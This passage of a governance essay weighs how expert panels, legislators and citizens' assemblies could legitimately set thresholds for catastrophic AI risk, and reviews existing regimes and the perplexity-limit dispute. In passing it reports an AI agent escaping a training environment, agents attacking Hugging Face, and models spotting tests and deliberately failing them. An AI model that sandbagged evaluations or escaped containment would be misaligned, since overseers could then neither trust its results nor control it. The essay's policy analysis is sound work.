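Fjørtoft argues that the more inductive risk an expert body runs, the more democratic input it needs to be legitimate. The risk grows with the chance of error and with the harm an error would do. An agency that applies well-tested science to a narrow subject may only need to be open about its value judgements. Independent central banks need somewhat more democratic input. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, needs much more, because migration is hard to predict and the agency's assessments can lead to action against migrants. Fjørtoft concludes that Frontex cannot base its legitimacy on a claim to be neutral and technical.

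An AI panel would probably rank at least as high as Frontex. The founders could agree on this without agreeing about the risk. The sceptical founder thinks any estimate is close to a guess, and the worried founder thinks a mistake could kill everyone. A panel whose verdict automatically triggered the licence would need more input than one that only advised Congress, because a more powerful body can do more damage when it is wrong.

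Some people would conclude the opposite, that high stakes are a reason to keep the public away from the decision. Few people would want a referendum on whether a reactor design is safe, and Fjørtoft does not want one either. The public's values should guide how experts weigh possible mistakes, but nobody should vote on what the evidence shows. A panel can also be independent of politicians and still take its values from the public, perhaps through surveys or deliberative forums.

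Badano's *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* focuses on the duties of individual scientists. Badano and Bonotti had earlier relied on Kuhn's five standards for science, such as accuracy and simplicity. Badano now says these are not enough, because scientists also need moral or political values to decide how much evidence suffices. Badano therefore argues that scientists who advise governments have a duty to follow public reason, relying on values that people with very different religions and philosophies could accept. Other researchers only have to be open about their value judgements, so that advisers can identify those judgements.

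Badano illustrates the danger with an imaginary decision by SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. Ministers ask whether a lockdown is still necessary to keep COVID-19 from spreading faster. If SAGE gave great weight to the interests of industry, it might demand more evidence that the lockdown was necessary, conclude that it was not, and lead ministers to lift it. SAGE's preference for industry would then have shaped the policy, though nobody outside SAGE had chosen that preference.

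Under public reason, advisers must also give basic rights and opportunities priority over general welfare. Badano applies this to a study of science and engineering faculty in which 41% of women and 47.2% of men stayed in their posts. Two standard statistical tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.047, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. Whether the gap counted as significant therefore depended on the choice of test and on how to treat a result exactly at the cut-off. Badano would have advisers treat it as significant, because missing real discrimination is worse than spending public money on an unnecessary programme.

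The same priority would probably make an AI panel worry more about a false all-clear than about lost profits. But the panel could not work out from it how much more to worry, and the sceptical founder could point out that a prison sentence also threatens a basic liberty. Badano expects advisers who follow public reason to keep disagreeing, and accepts that their committees may have to vote.

### Whether experts should decide

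Since experts cannot keep values out of an assessment, someone might suggest letting them choose the threshold too. This would be a small step towards epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Its proponents argue that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know the answers better than others, and that those people should therefore rule.

Estlund grants the first two claims but calls the step to the conclusion the expert/boss fallacy. *Re-Reading Estlund* (Cerovac, 2021) emphasises that he accepts that experts might often make better decisions than a democracy. He objects that any claim that particular people are experts on political questions is open to qualified objection, so nobody can justify rule by those people to everyone. A safety researcher may know a great deal about how AI models fail, but it is much easier to reject the further claim that she knows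 best how much danger other people should accept.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Estlund makes epistocracy look more despotic than it needs to be. A country could give judges extra votes on criminal justice and teachers extra votes on education, so almost everyone would have more say on some subjects and less on others. An AI panel that set its own threshold would be a limited epistocracy of this kind.

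Lippert-Rasmussen also attacks Estlund's argument that educated voters might have hidden biases. The rest of the electorate might have them too, and majorities have sometimes been more prejudiced than an educated minority. A country has to give people either equal or unequal votes, so a suspicion that applies to both systems is not a reason to prefer either.

This answers a bare suspicion well, but it gives less support to an AI panel. Giving experts more power, unlike giving equal votes, requires everyone to accept that the experts judge better. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that strong enough evidence could put that claim beyond qualified objection. Nobody has such evidence for judgments about the risk of catastrophe this century, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that one person is better than another at deciding how much risk is worth running.

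Lippert-Rasmussen does not think superior knowledge automatically confers authority either, but his reason is different: people may work harder to carry out decisions they helped make, so a second-best decision made by everyone can have better results than the best decision made by experts. This matters for an AI regulator because it would depend partly on developers' cooperation.

Cerovac shows how Estlund's theory can give experts a special role without giving them the right to rule. People can be equal in authorising decisions even if some have more influence in making them. Members of Congress, for example, have far more influence over legislation than ordinary voters, but this is compatible with equality because every citizen has one vote in choosing them. If citizens or their representatives authorise an expert panel on AI, its members can also have special influence, which comes from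 the authorisation rather than from their expertise.

This makes the panel easier to justify to the sceptical founder. She can deny that its members understand the risk better than she does, but she can less easily deny that Congress chose them and can replace them. The procedure as a whole still needs some tendency to reach correct answers, so Congress could not hand the question to an astrologer. Congress also has to know what it is authorising. If the panel treated a false all-clear as 20 times as bad as a needless licence without disclosing it, Congress would not have authorised that weighting.

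### Fixing the threshold in advance

In the simplest division of work, legislators set the standard and experts apply it. Cairns, in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, compares this to legislatures defining crimes and juries deciding cases. In a notorious slander trial, most of the public may be certain that the defendant is guilty, but the jurors should ignore public opinion because the public has already had its say through the law that defines slander. Cairns adds that scientists would get little else done if they had to consult the public on every value judgement.

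The World Health Organization's (WHO) response to swine flu in 2009 is a warning against changing a standard during a case. In 2003 its guidelines said that a pandemic involved "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". It dropped that wording in May 2009, while swine flu was spreading, and declared a pandemic in June. The declaration was a strong recommendation that governments activate their response plans, which they had written with the earlier wording in mind. The virus turned out to be mild overall. The Council of Europe complained that the WHO had changed its criteria, and the WHO replied that it had changed a description, not a definition. Its director-general and a committee of 15 people had deliberated in private and decided to declare the pandemic. The WHO's 194 member states had met in May but had not discussed the definition.

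An AI agency would invite the same suspicion if its panel reported a risk of 0.8% and the agency then lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.5%. Congress should therefore fix the threshold before the panel reports, and any change should apply only to later assessments. The WHO's concern was reasonable, since nobody yet knew how deadly the virus was and more people might have died if it had waited. A fixed AI threshold could also fail to cover a danger that Congress had not foreseen. Congress could therefore allow short emergency measures that lapse unless it votes to extend them.

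Once the public has helped to define the category, Cairns would let experts decide how much evidence is enough to apply it. The comparison with juries supports giving legislators more control, because the law also requires jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. Congress could similarly tell the panel how much worse it should consider a false all-clear than a needless licence.

The panel would still need discretion over smaller judgements, such as how to classify a borderline incident. Legislators sometimes allow discretion deliberately. Cairns cites American disability rules that define "disability" loosely so that officials can treat unusual cases fairly.

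### Science courts and citizens' assemblies

Legislators may not know what threshold their voters would choose after thinking about it. Opinion polls are little help. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they offer "only broad indicators" of how people might judge different proposals. A poll could show that most people want AI regulation without showing whether they would prefer a threshold of 0.5% or 0.25%.

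The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has proposed science courts for disputes of this kind. As Cairns describes them, experts argue before a representative sample of citizens for different ways of settling a value judgement. The citizens question the experts, deliberate and choose. In such a court, Christiano and LeCun might argue about how seriously to treat the attack on Hugging Face when nobody can be sure what it shows. Months of discussion hardly changed the forecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament, so a citizen jury is unlikely to discover the true probability of catastrophe in a few days, but it is better placed to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

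The philosopher Andrew Schroeder favours a cheaper method, in which scientists would look up what the public values in existing research and follow the more common view where they could not accommodate everyone. Cairns objects that minorities could lose their influence this way, but also doubts that a science court would treat everyone equally, because fair rules do not remove differences in power outside the court. If the WHO's member states acted as the jury, poorer countries might hesitate to vote against their creditors. Companies' spending on advertising could influence an American science court on AI before it met.

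In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have. Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that this cannot reassure a rival company if the evaluators judge each lab by thresholds the lab has set for itself. They call for a global citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments. Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The point about thresholds also holds within one country, since neither founder would have much reason to trust a limit that an AI company had set for itself.

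Assemblies have begun to discuss AI and digital technology, but they have not done anything as specific as setting a threshold for catastrophic risk. A Citizens' Panel on Artificial Intelligence, convened under Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, first met over a weekend in Brussels in February 2024, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies. About 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to discuss responsible digital technology and make recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

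Global efforts are at an earlier stage. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes an assembly that was then being set up, with an initial focus on climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026.

An assembly could consider how much people would give up to avoid a catastrophe, who should bear the burden and when a prison sentence would be fair. It would be poorly suited to investigating an AI system that had just escaped its test environment, because that requires specialists and a quick answer. But it could decide beforehand what officials may do in such an emergency, and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

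The members of an assembly chosen by lot should probably not have the last word. Choosing them this way is fair only in the limited sense that Estlund's coin toss is fair, because most people would have had only a chance of being selected and could not vote the members out. The assembly could recommend a threshold and explain its reasons, and Congress could then adopt or reject the threshold in a public vote.

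### What precautionary rules add

Precautionary rules are an alternative to the threshold formula for cases where nobody has a reliable probability. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the 1998 Wingspread conference and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

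The sceptical founder could accept the Rio version, because she has never demanded certainty. Under it, she could not defeat a licence merely by pointing out that nobody has proved AI dangerous. But she could still argue that the licence was not cost-effective, and answering her would require estimates of the risk and of how much the licence would reduce it.

Stricter rules are meant to avoid such estimates. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* campaign calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI because of the risk of extinction. One rule that could support this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Peterson, excludes any option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome below some limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions raise the risk, and if there is any chance they are right, the rule taken literally would exclude the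 prohibition too. Its defenders could exempt very small probabilities, but they would then need a threshold after all.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule than Tokson, recommending maximin only if four conditions hold. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, people must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat must be realistic. The worried founder would say that AI meets all four. The sceptical founder could accept the first and third but reject the second, because AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions of people, and the fourth, because she considers a takeover unrealistic. Her objection about cures is plausibly legitimate, since it concerns other people's lives and not only her profits.

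Where the burden of proof falls can decide the dispute even if the risk remains unknown. Nobody can show whether the risk this century is above or below 1%, so developers would fail if they had to show it was below, and the government would fail if it had to show it was above. Some writers propose sharing the burden. The government would have to produce some evidence of a serious threat, and developers would have to supply information about their systems. This would suit AI, because a company that can operate freely until someone proves harm has little incentive to look for evidence of danger.

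Other precautionary rules tell assessors to give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics object that this distorts people's beliefs over time, and the sceptical founder could with good reason call such a panel biased. If lawmakers want to be cautious, they can instead lower the threshold or tell the panel to treat a false all-clear as the worse mistake. The founder might oppose either choice, but she could see what they had decided and campaign to change it.

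## The features an AI risk procedure would need, and how existing ones compare

A founder who can see how lawmakers set a threshold can campaign to change it. To accept a verdict she dislikes in the meantime, she also needs good reason to trust the process that produced it. Arguments by Estlund, Kappel, Cooke and others suggest ten features that would help give both founders such a reason. The list is a reconstruction, because none of them drew it up for AI.

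1. Lawmakers fix the question and the action threshold before anyone knows the result. Otherwise whoever dislikes the result can change the definition, as critics accused the WHO of doing in 2009.
2. The assessors neither gain nor lose by the verdict. The worried founder has little reason to believe a company that clears its own model, and the sceptical founder has little reason to believe a group whose funding grows with public alarm.
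3. Whoever appoints the members ignores their known estimates. The founders can commit to a panel in advance only if they cannot predict its verdict from its membership.
4. The panel publishes its evidence and reasoning. On Estlund's theory people need not obey a wildly unreasonable finding, but they cannot recognise one without seeing what it rests on.
5. Advocates for a high and a low estimate both challenge the draft. They will find errors that a friendly reviewer would miss, and the loser cannot complain that nobody put her case.
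6. The panel records dissent. Votes of 9–0 and 5–4 may have the same legal effect, but the founders should revise their own estimates less after the second.
7. Someone scores the parts of the assessment that can be checked. Without a record, the claim that the panel beats chance is only an assertion.
8. The panel revises its verdict on set dates. If the loser could demand a review after every new model, the verdict would settle nothing, and if nobody could ever demand one, it would go on binding people after the evidence had changed.
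9. People on either side can appeal. Estlund's jailer may contest a sentence before he carries it out, and a developer with private test results needs somewhere to take them.
10. The law states when a verdict does not bind. Proof of bribery might release people from it, as might a finding far outside everything submitted in evidence. Without stated limits, each developer would decide for herself whether the panel had gone too far.

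Challenge and scoring do most to make a panel accurate, while the other features mainly remove reasons to suspect it. A panel with all ten features could still misjudge this century's AI risk, but the side that lost would find it much harder to blame the panel's procedure.

### Where the features conflict

Publishing all the evidence would sometimes be dangerous. If a panel explained exactly how a model had helped testers plan a biological attack, it would be giving readers instructions for one. Publishing a company's training methods would help competitors build stronger models sooner.

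The second problem arose when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

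This shows a sceptic how much she is taking on trust but does not let her check anything. It is a decent compromise for a review that both sides volunteered for. For a binding rule, the panel could let each side nominate experts to read the secret evidence and state publicly whether the conclusion followed from it.

Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that built them, so it is hard to find assessors who are both knowledgeable and independent. The SSHAC process for assessing earthquake hazards suggests a solution. Company researchers could present data and argue for their interpretation, while people with no stake in the result would evaluate the data and arguments.

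Appointing members without regard to their estimates can also produce a lopsided panel. If appointers drew nine members at random from a large field split evenly between two camps, one camp or the other would get at least seven seats about 18% of the time. The appointers could prevent this only by asking candidates for their estimates, which would let each side fight over the seats. The founders would probably do better to accept the risk of a lopsided panel and get their balance from the advocates, whom each side would choose for their views.

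Appeals take time, so Congress would have to decide whether training may continue while one is pending. A developer allowed to keep training during her appeal could finish the model before she loses, but one made to stop could lose a year to a mistaken ruling. The same problem arises when the worried founder appeals against an all-clear, because the model could be finished before he wins, or a pause could delay a project that was rightly cleared. Whichever default Congress chose would favour either the developer or the founder.

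### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is its second edition. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. More than 30 people wrote the report, and outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers took up comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

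The report was only partly independent of the people with an interest in its findings. According to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, the British government commissioned the report and the UK AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat. The industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, could comment, but the writers decided what to change.

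The contributors also held very different opinions. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan a senior adviser, although their essay had argued that no existing estimate of extinction risk could justify restrictions. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned publicly about extinction, were also senior advisers. The sceptical founder might still object that Bengio, the chair, has the final say and signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority.

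The report is acceptable to so many people partly because it avoids a verdict. It recommends no specific policies, and its executive summary puts no probability on loss of control. The summary says that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk but are improving in relevant areas, a claim both founders could probably accept. The report mentions that contributors "differ on some points", but the review process it describes has no stage for writers to register dissent.

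The International AI Safety Report's conclusions also age quickly. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Interim updates help. Two appeared between the first and second editions, including the *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition also contains forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which people can score later.

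Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lead to useless or harmful rules and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report gives legislators better material for that choice but doesn't make it for them. If Congress wanted to use the report to trigger a licence, it would first have to ask Bengio and colleagues a question they haven't yet needed to answer.

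### The European Union's rules

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As adopted, it allowed the European Commission to start fining these providers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

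Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its Safety and Security chapter, they are expected to analyse four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Each provider sets its own criteria for an acceptable level of risk, assesses its model against them and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The threshold is therefore set before the result is known, as the founders would want, but the company being assessed sets it. The code also normally calls for independent outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary.

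The Act's reassessment rule resembles the one the founders might adopt for losers who want to be released. If the Commission classifies a model as posing systemic risk, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only by giving new reasons. Someone who thinks the Commission has wrongly left a model out has no equivalent right, and would have to rely on the Act's panel of independent scientists to raise an alert.

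Regulators also have to decide how much testing they may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) give the evaluators' view in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Some work for the AI Office and others for organisations that test models, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and the test for proportionality has three parts.

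An evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, be relevant to the risk in question and follow good measurement practice. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

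Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that a criminal will use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in public software, comparing three tests. HonestCyberEval takes few resources and points the model to the faulty lines of code. BountyBench is closer to what security experts do but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to take the most resources. None makes the others redundant, because each provides a level of information that the others can't provide with fewer resources. A regulator might therefore start with HonestCyberEval and move to a harder test only if there were signs of danger.

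Some invented figures show why this is sensible. Suppose 10% of new models can hack well enough to be dangerous. Models get so much help on the first test that a dangerous one fails only 5% of the time, while a harmless one fails 70% of the time. A model that fails then has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has a 26% chance of being dangerous, so it needs a harder test.

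The inference depends on models performing as well as they can on the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If half the dangerous models detected the cheap test and deliberately failed it, a model that failed would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator could no longer clear it on that basis.

The approach is also partly circular, because how much testing is proportionate depends partly on how risky the model is, which the tests are meant to establish. The sceptical founder would say that her low estimate makes all the expensive tests disproportionate, and the worried founder would say the reverse. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting from early indicators, such as the training data and the expected number of users, and updating as results arrive. They add that the EU's precautionary principle weighs considerably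 in favour of continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough.

They write that choosing the right balance "requires a scientifically grounded normative judgment", and do not claim that science can settle how much confidence is enough. In practice the regulator makes that judgement, and courts allow it some discretion on complex technical questions. A founder who appealed could therefore win by showing that the regulator had ignored a cheaper and equally informative test, but would find it harder to win by weighing the same evidence differently.

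### California's SB 53

California relies more on public disclosure than on supervision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

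Like Trahan's federal bill, SB 53 quantifies the harm that counts as catastrophic but not its likelihood, so no level of estimated risk obliges a developer to stop. No state official decides whether a model is too dangerous. A developer with a very permissive framework could publish an alarming assessment, release the model and still comply, as long as it described everything truthfully.

Truthfulness is hard to check from outside, and developers are allowed to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, though they must describe what sort of material they removed and why. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers. This protection partly substitutes for recorded dissent, since a company's own researchers may be the only people who know that its published assessment omits a serious objection.

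The worried founder would say that all this paperwork prevents nothing. The sceptical founder has less to object to, because she only has to explain how she would find out whether her model is dangerous, not accept that it is.

### Developers' own frameworks and outside review

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risk as their models became more capable. A typical framework consists of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company promises to add certain safeguards before it goes further. The company writes the commitment, runs the test, interprets the result and can later rewrite the commitment. This gives the worried founder little to rely on, though the sceptical founder has no reason to fear it.

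Companies can voluntarily make expensive decisions. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But nobody outside a company can use a voluntary framework to demand such a pause or to decide when it should end.

Companies have begun to promise more outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering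 whether to make the accord binding.

Landemore and Tang found the promise to admit independent evaluators inadequate for rivals, but outsiders would still learn a lot from such evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research done by AI.

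According to METR's assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Access to the confidential evidence would therefore not be enough for the founders to agree. They would also need a shared way to turn uncertain evidence into a decision.

| Procedure | Who assesses | Who decides what to do | What binds | Main features missing |
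|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers under a chair, with wide review | Governments, if they choose to act | Nothing | A fixed question and threshold, recorded dissent, appeal |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The provider, usually with outside evaluators | The provider first, supervised by the European Commission | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The code itself is voluntary | Independent assessors, a common risk threshold, full publication, appeal against an all-clear |
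| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Duties to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents | Independent assessors, a common risk threshold, organised challenge, appeal against an all-clear |
| Developers' frameworks with outside review | The developer, sometimes with evaluators such as METR | The developer | Its own promises, unless a law enforces them | Independent decisions, a threshold the developer cannot change, full publication, appeal |

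None of these procedures was designed to give people a duty to comply with a risk estimate they reject, so their missing features are not necessarily defects. The most important gap for the founders is that none of the four has an independent body that decides whether the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold that applies to every company.

### The dispute over perplexity

A government could avoid estimating the probability of catastrophe by limiting how capable AI models may become. The founders might agree on a model's score even if they disagreed about its danger. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed which score to use, and their exchange shows how hard even that choice can be.

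OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise at the token that actually comes next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores are better. Pachocki applied the measure to base models. These have finished pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, but haven't gone through the later stages that teach them to reason and follow instructions.

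Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

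A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. As Constantin points out, the post does not propose a first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or specify the consequences if they don't.

Coverage under the European and Californian rules depends on the amount of computing used in training. Perplexity has an advantage over that measure because companies keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power. A limit on perplexity would catch much of that improvement, which a limit on computing would miss. A METR employee makes this argument in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

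Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to collaborate and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn from rewards.

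OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before answering, so a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of it.

Companies usually want their models to score well on benchmarks, but under a limit they would want them to appear weaker. A company could leave computer code out of pretraining, so that its base model predicted code badly, and then teach the model to program later. The third objection is that a company that had reached the limit could likewise spend its remaining computing power on reinforcement learning, which the limit does not count.

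The scores are not comparable between companies, either. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total surprise of 91. If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 170, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and about 0.54. A shared limit of 0.60 would then stop the second company but not the first.

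Evaluators could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text. OpenAI used a sample of its own code, which no competitor would accept as a neutral test. Someone independent would have to keep the shared text secret so that nobody could train on it or deliberately avoid it.

Models can also pass a limit before anyone has agreed on it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, a model series would take about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68, so reviews every six months would catch it inside the window. At the recent rate, it would take less than seven weeks and could cross the window between reviews.

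Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would come under strain as companies found other ways to improve their models. The warning still holds, although the 2026 figures supersede Caputo's view that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, and progress in pretraining then sped up again, so a rule that measured only one of them would have missed a period of rapid progress.

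Both companies want a way to slow the most dangerous development but disagree about what to measure. The sceptical founder does not share their alarm, so she has even less reason to accept a particular score as a sign of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores on OpenAI's graph. Without such predictions, a limit of 0.68 is precise but arbitrary. An independent body could choose the measure, but it would have to explain why that score was dangerous, and the founders would again be arguing about the risk.

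### Rules that require only an assessment

A duty to assess models and report the results can rest on weaker premises than a licensing requirement, which assumes that some models are dangerous enough to need a licence. Companies know things about their models that other people do not, those facts could affect other people's safety, and discovering them is much less burdensome than stopping development. The sceptical founder can accept all this without changing her estimate of the risk. Even Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good if the risk turns out to be negligible, and better information about AI systems would still be useful in that case.

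She may even have a reason to want the assessment. Suppose that a needless licence would mean a loss of 100 units and a false all-clear a loss of 1,000. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk exceeds the threshold. With no assessment, she would oppose the licence, because she would expect to lose 95 units with it (95% of 100) and only 50 without it (5% of 1,000).

Now suppose Congress follows an assessment that is right 80% of the time. She would expect to lose 19 units from needless licences (95% × 20% × 100) and 10 from false all-clears (5% × 20% × 1,000), or 29 in total. The assessment is therefore worth up to 21 units to her, even though she thinks it will probably confirm her existing view.

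This depends on how she compares the two mistakes. If she thought a false all-clear was less than about five times as bad as a needless licence, no verdict of that reliability could persuade her to support a licence, and she would see no point in paying for the verdict. She might also doubt the 80%, or object that the duty to look is not entirely neutral, since nobody makes companies study dangers that everyone considers absurd. The duty does assume that there might be a danger to find, but this is a much weaker assumption than that the risk exceeds 1%, and a Turing Award winner's lack of concern is not enough to make the possibility absurd.

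Some policy experts also favour disclosure over stricter rules, although their reasons may differ from the founders'. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of measure. The specialists were not very optimistic about any of them, and grew more sceptical that most were feasible. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to discover and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least.

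The low rating for mandatory audits matters because a compulsory audit is also a kind of assessment. A rule that only requires information can still be intrusive and expensive, and it would need the kind of justification that Mougan and colleagues describe. The survey is also a weak guide to late 2026, because the specialists answered before the EU's duties took effect, before California passed SB 53 and well before the attack on Hugging Face.

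An assessment rule does not specify what to do about a bad result. If the worried founder read that a competitor's model had a 5% chance of escaping control, he would be no safer. The competitor might read the same report and decide that 5% was acceptable. They would still lack the common answer that, on Estlund's theory, helps give people a duty to comply.

Published assessments could make a later panel easier to accept, though, because they would provide forecasts to score, disputes to study and examples of how companies behave when a result is inconvenient for them.

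Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that includes both kinds of rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his first three principles as required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. The sceptical founder could support all three without changing her 0.1% estimate. The fourth principle is a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the fifth is to pace development at the frontier. These last two would restrict what she may build even if her own assessment had found no danger, so she could fairly ask who had decided it was too risky, and how.

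## Whether the procedure can bind people in other countries

If Congress adopted the speed limit that Amodei proposes, it would restrict American developers, who can at least vote in congressional elections, but it would also affect people abroad who can't. A founder in Brazil might need an American licence to keep selling access to her models in the United States. Her neighbour, who has never used AI, might die in a catastrophe because an American panel wrongly declared a model safe. Neither would have had any say in who sat on the panel or what threshold it applied.

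Estlund's theory is about people who share a way of making decisions. An American who dislikes a verdict can campaign against it and vote out the legislators who set up the panel. If she has a duty to comply in the meantime, that is partly because she is one of the people the procedure belongs to. The procedure does not belong to the Brazilians, so they lack this reason to comply.

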